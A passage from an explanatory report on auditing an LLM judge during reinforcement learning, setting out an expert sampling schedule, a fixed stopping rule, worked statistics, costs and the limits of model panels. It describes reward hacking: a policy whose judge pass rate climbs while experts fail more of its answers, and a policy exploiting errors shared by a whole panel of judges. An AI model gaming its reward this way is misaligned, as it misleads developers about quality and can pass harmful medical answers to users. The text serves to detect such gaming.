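| Steps 100, 200 and 300 | 100 random answers each time | Estimate quality and the judge's error rates |
| Steps 100, 200 and 300 | 30 targeted answers each time | Look for new kinds of error |
| Steps 100, 200 and 300 | 30 pairs each time, comparing the policy with its previous checkpoint | Find faults that the rubric leaves out |
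| Before release | 300 random answers | Estimate the final quality |

The questions come from a set that the policy never trains on, and the experts don't see the judge's verdicts. For each pair, they choose the answer that is better overall, without the rubric or knowing which checkpoint produced which answer.

The developer also needs a stopping rule, fixed in advance so that a rising reward score can't tempt anyone to ignore bad news. Before training, the experts failed 24 of the 132 answers that the judge passed, or 18%. The developer stops training and returns to the last sound checkpoint if either of these happens:

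- The experts fail more than 30% of the randomly sampled answers that the judge passed.
- The experts prefer the previous checkpoint's answer in at least 20 of the 30 pairs.

If the true share of bad answers among those the judge passes stayed at 18%, the first condition would cause a false alarm in less than 1% of checks. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the second would cause one in about 5% of checks. Thirty pairs are enough to detect a large decline. If experts preferred the earlier answers as often as the panel of models did in the previous section (78% of the time), 30 pairs would trigger the rule about 95% of the time.

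Suppose the revised rubric leaves the judge's error rates unchanged, and the random samples give these results:

| Checkpoint | Judge passes | Experts pass | Judge's passes that the experts fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 60% | 18% |
| Step 100 | 75% | 68% | 19% |
| Step 200 | 84% | 70% | 25% |
| Step 300 | 90% | 62% | 38% |

Step 300 is the best checkpoint by the judge's pass rate. The experts' pass rate has fallen by 8 points since step 200, but with 100 answers in each sample, the drop could be due to chance. The 38% in the last column is clearer evidence, because it is well above both the limit and the starting level. The developer returns to step 200 and either stops there or uses the newly found errors to repair the judge before continuing training.

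The sample before release has to be fresh, because the developer chose step 200 partly for its good result. If three checkpoints were equally good, the best-looking one would appear about 4 points better than it was. If the experts pass 210 of the 300 new answers, the estimated pass rate is 70%, give or take 5 points, and the gain over the original 60% is unlikely to be chance. If none of the 300 is dangerous, the developer can also be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the model's answers are. With a sample of 100, that limit would be 3%.

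### Cost, delay and scarce experts

This schedule needs 1,080 expert judgments, which would take physicians 90 hours at five minutes each, or 180 hours with two physicians per answer. Having one physician score each of the 28,800 answers in training would take 2,400 hours. Even 90 hours may be too many for a small developer. The targeted samples and the check at step 100 are the easiest to give up, and the sample before release should be cut last.

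The developer can keep training while experts label answers from a saved checkpoint, which avoids wasting expensive computing time. If the labels come back two days later and trigger the stopping rule, the developer loses at most two days of training.

A shortage of qualified people is harder to solve with money. Developers can save experts' time by having them check a model's reference answers instead of writing new ones, or by using experts' existing work, as Li and colleagues did with published papers. Lay people can check whether an answer is polite or follows the requested format. Where only a few specialists can recognize a dangerous answer, they should check the random samples first. Disagreements between the judge and another model can help developers choose what the specialists check next.

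### What a panel of other models can replace

A panel of models costs little, can check every checkpoint, and is good at showing whether results depend on the choice of judge. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes training data based on GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts on 2,400 legal answers. When three other models judged the same answers, 91.7% of the resulting preference pairs kept their direction and 1.2% reversed. The data would therefore have been much the same with another judge, but this check doesn't show whether lawyers would agree with the verdicts, so it can't replace expert labels.

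Prasad and colleagues had a third model, GLM-5.2, judge all 1,258 runs. It agreed with GPT-5.4 on 96.4% of them and with Claude on 93.5%. This agreement makes it less likely that the first two judges favoured agents from their own companies. GLM-5.2's verdicts can't settle the five cases where people disagreed with both judges, because a third model may make the same mistake.

A panel of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 would have been a misleading standard for the academic papers. Both usually preferred the models' writing, so their agreement would have made the reward look sound. Even the three-model panel in the previous section had been compared with experts only on ordinary answers.

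A developer can still use a panel to reduce the number of expert labels, by using its verdicts to decide when to collect them. If the panel suddenly rejects more of the answers that the judge passes, the developer can bring the next expert audit forward. If the panel's rejection rate doesn't change, the audit should go ahead as planned, because the policy may have learned to exploit an error that the whole panel shares.
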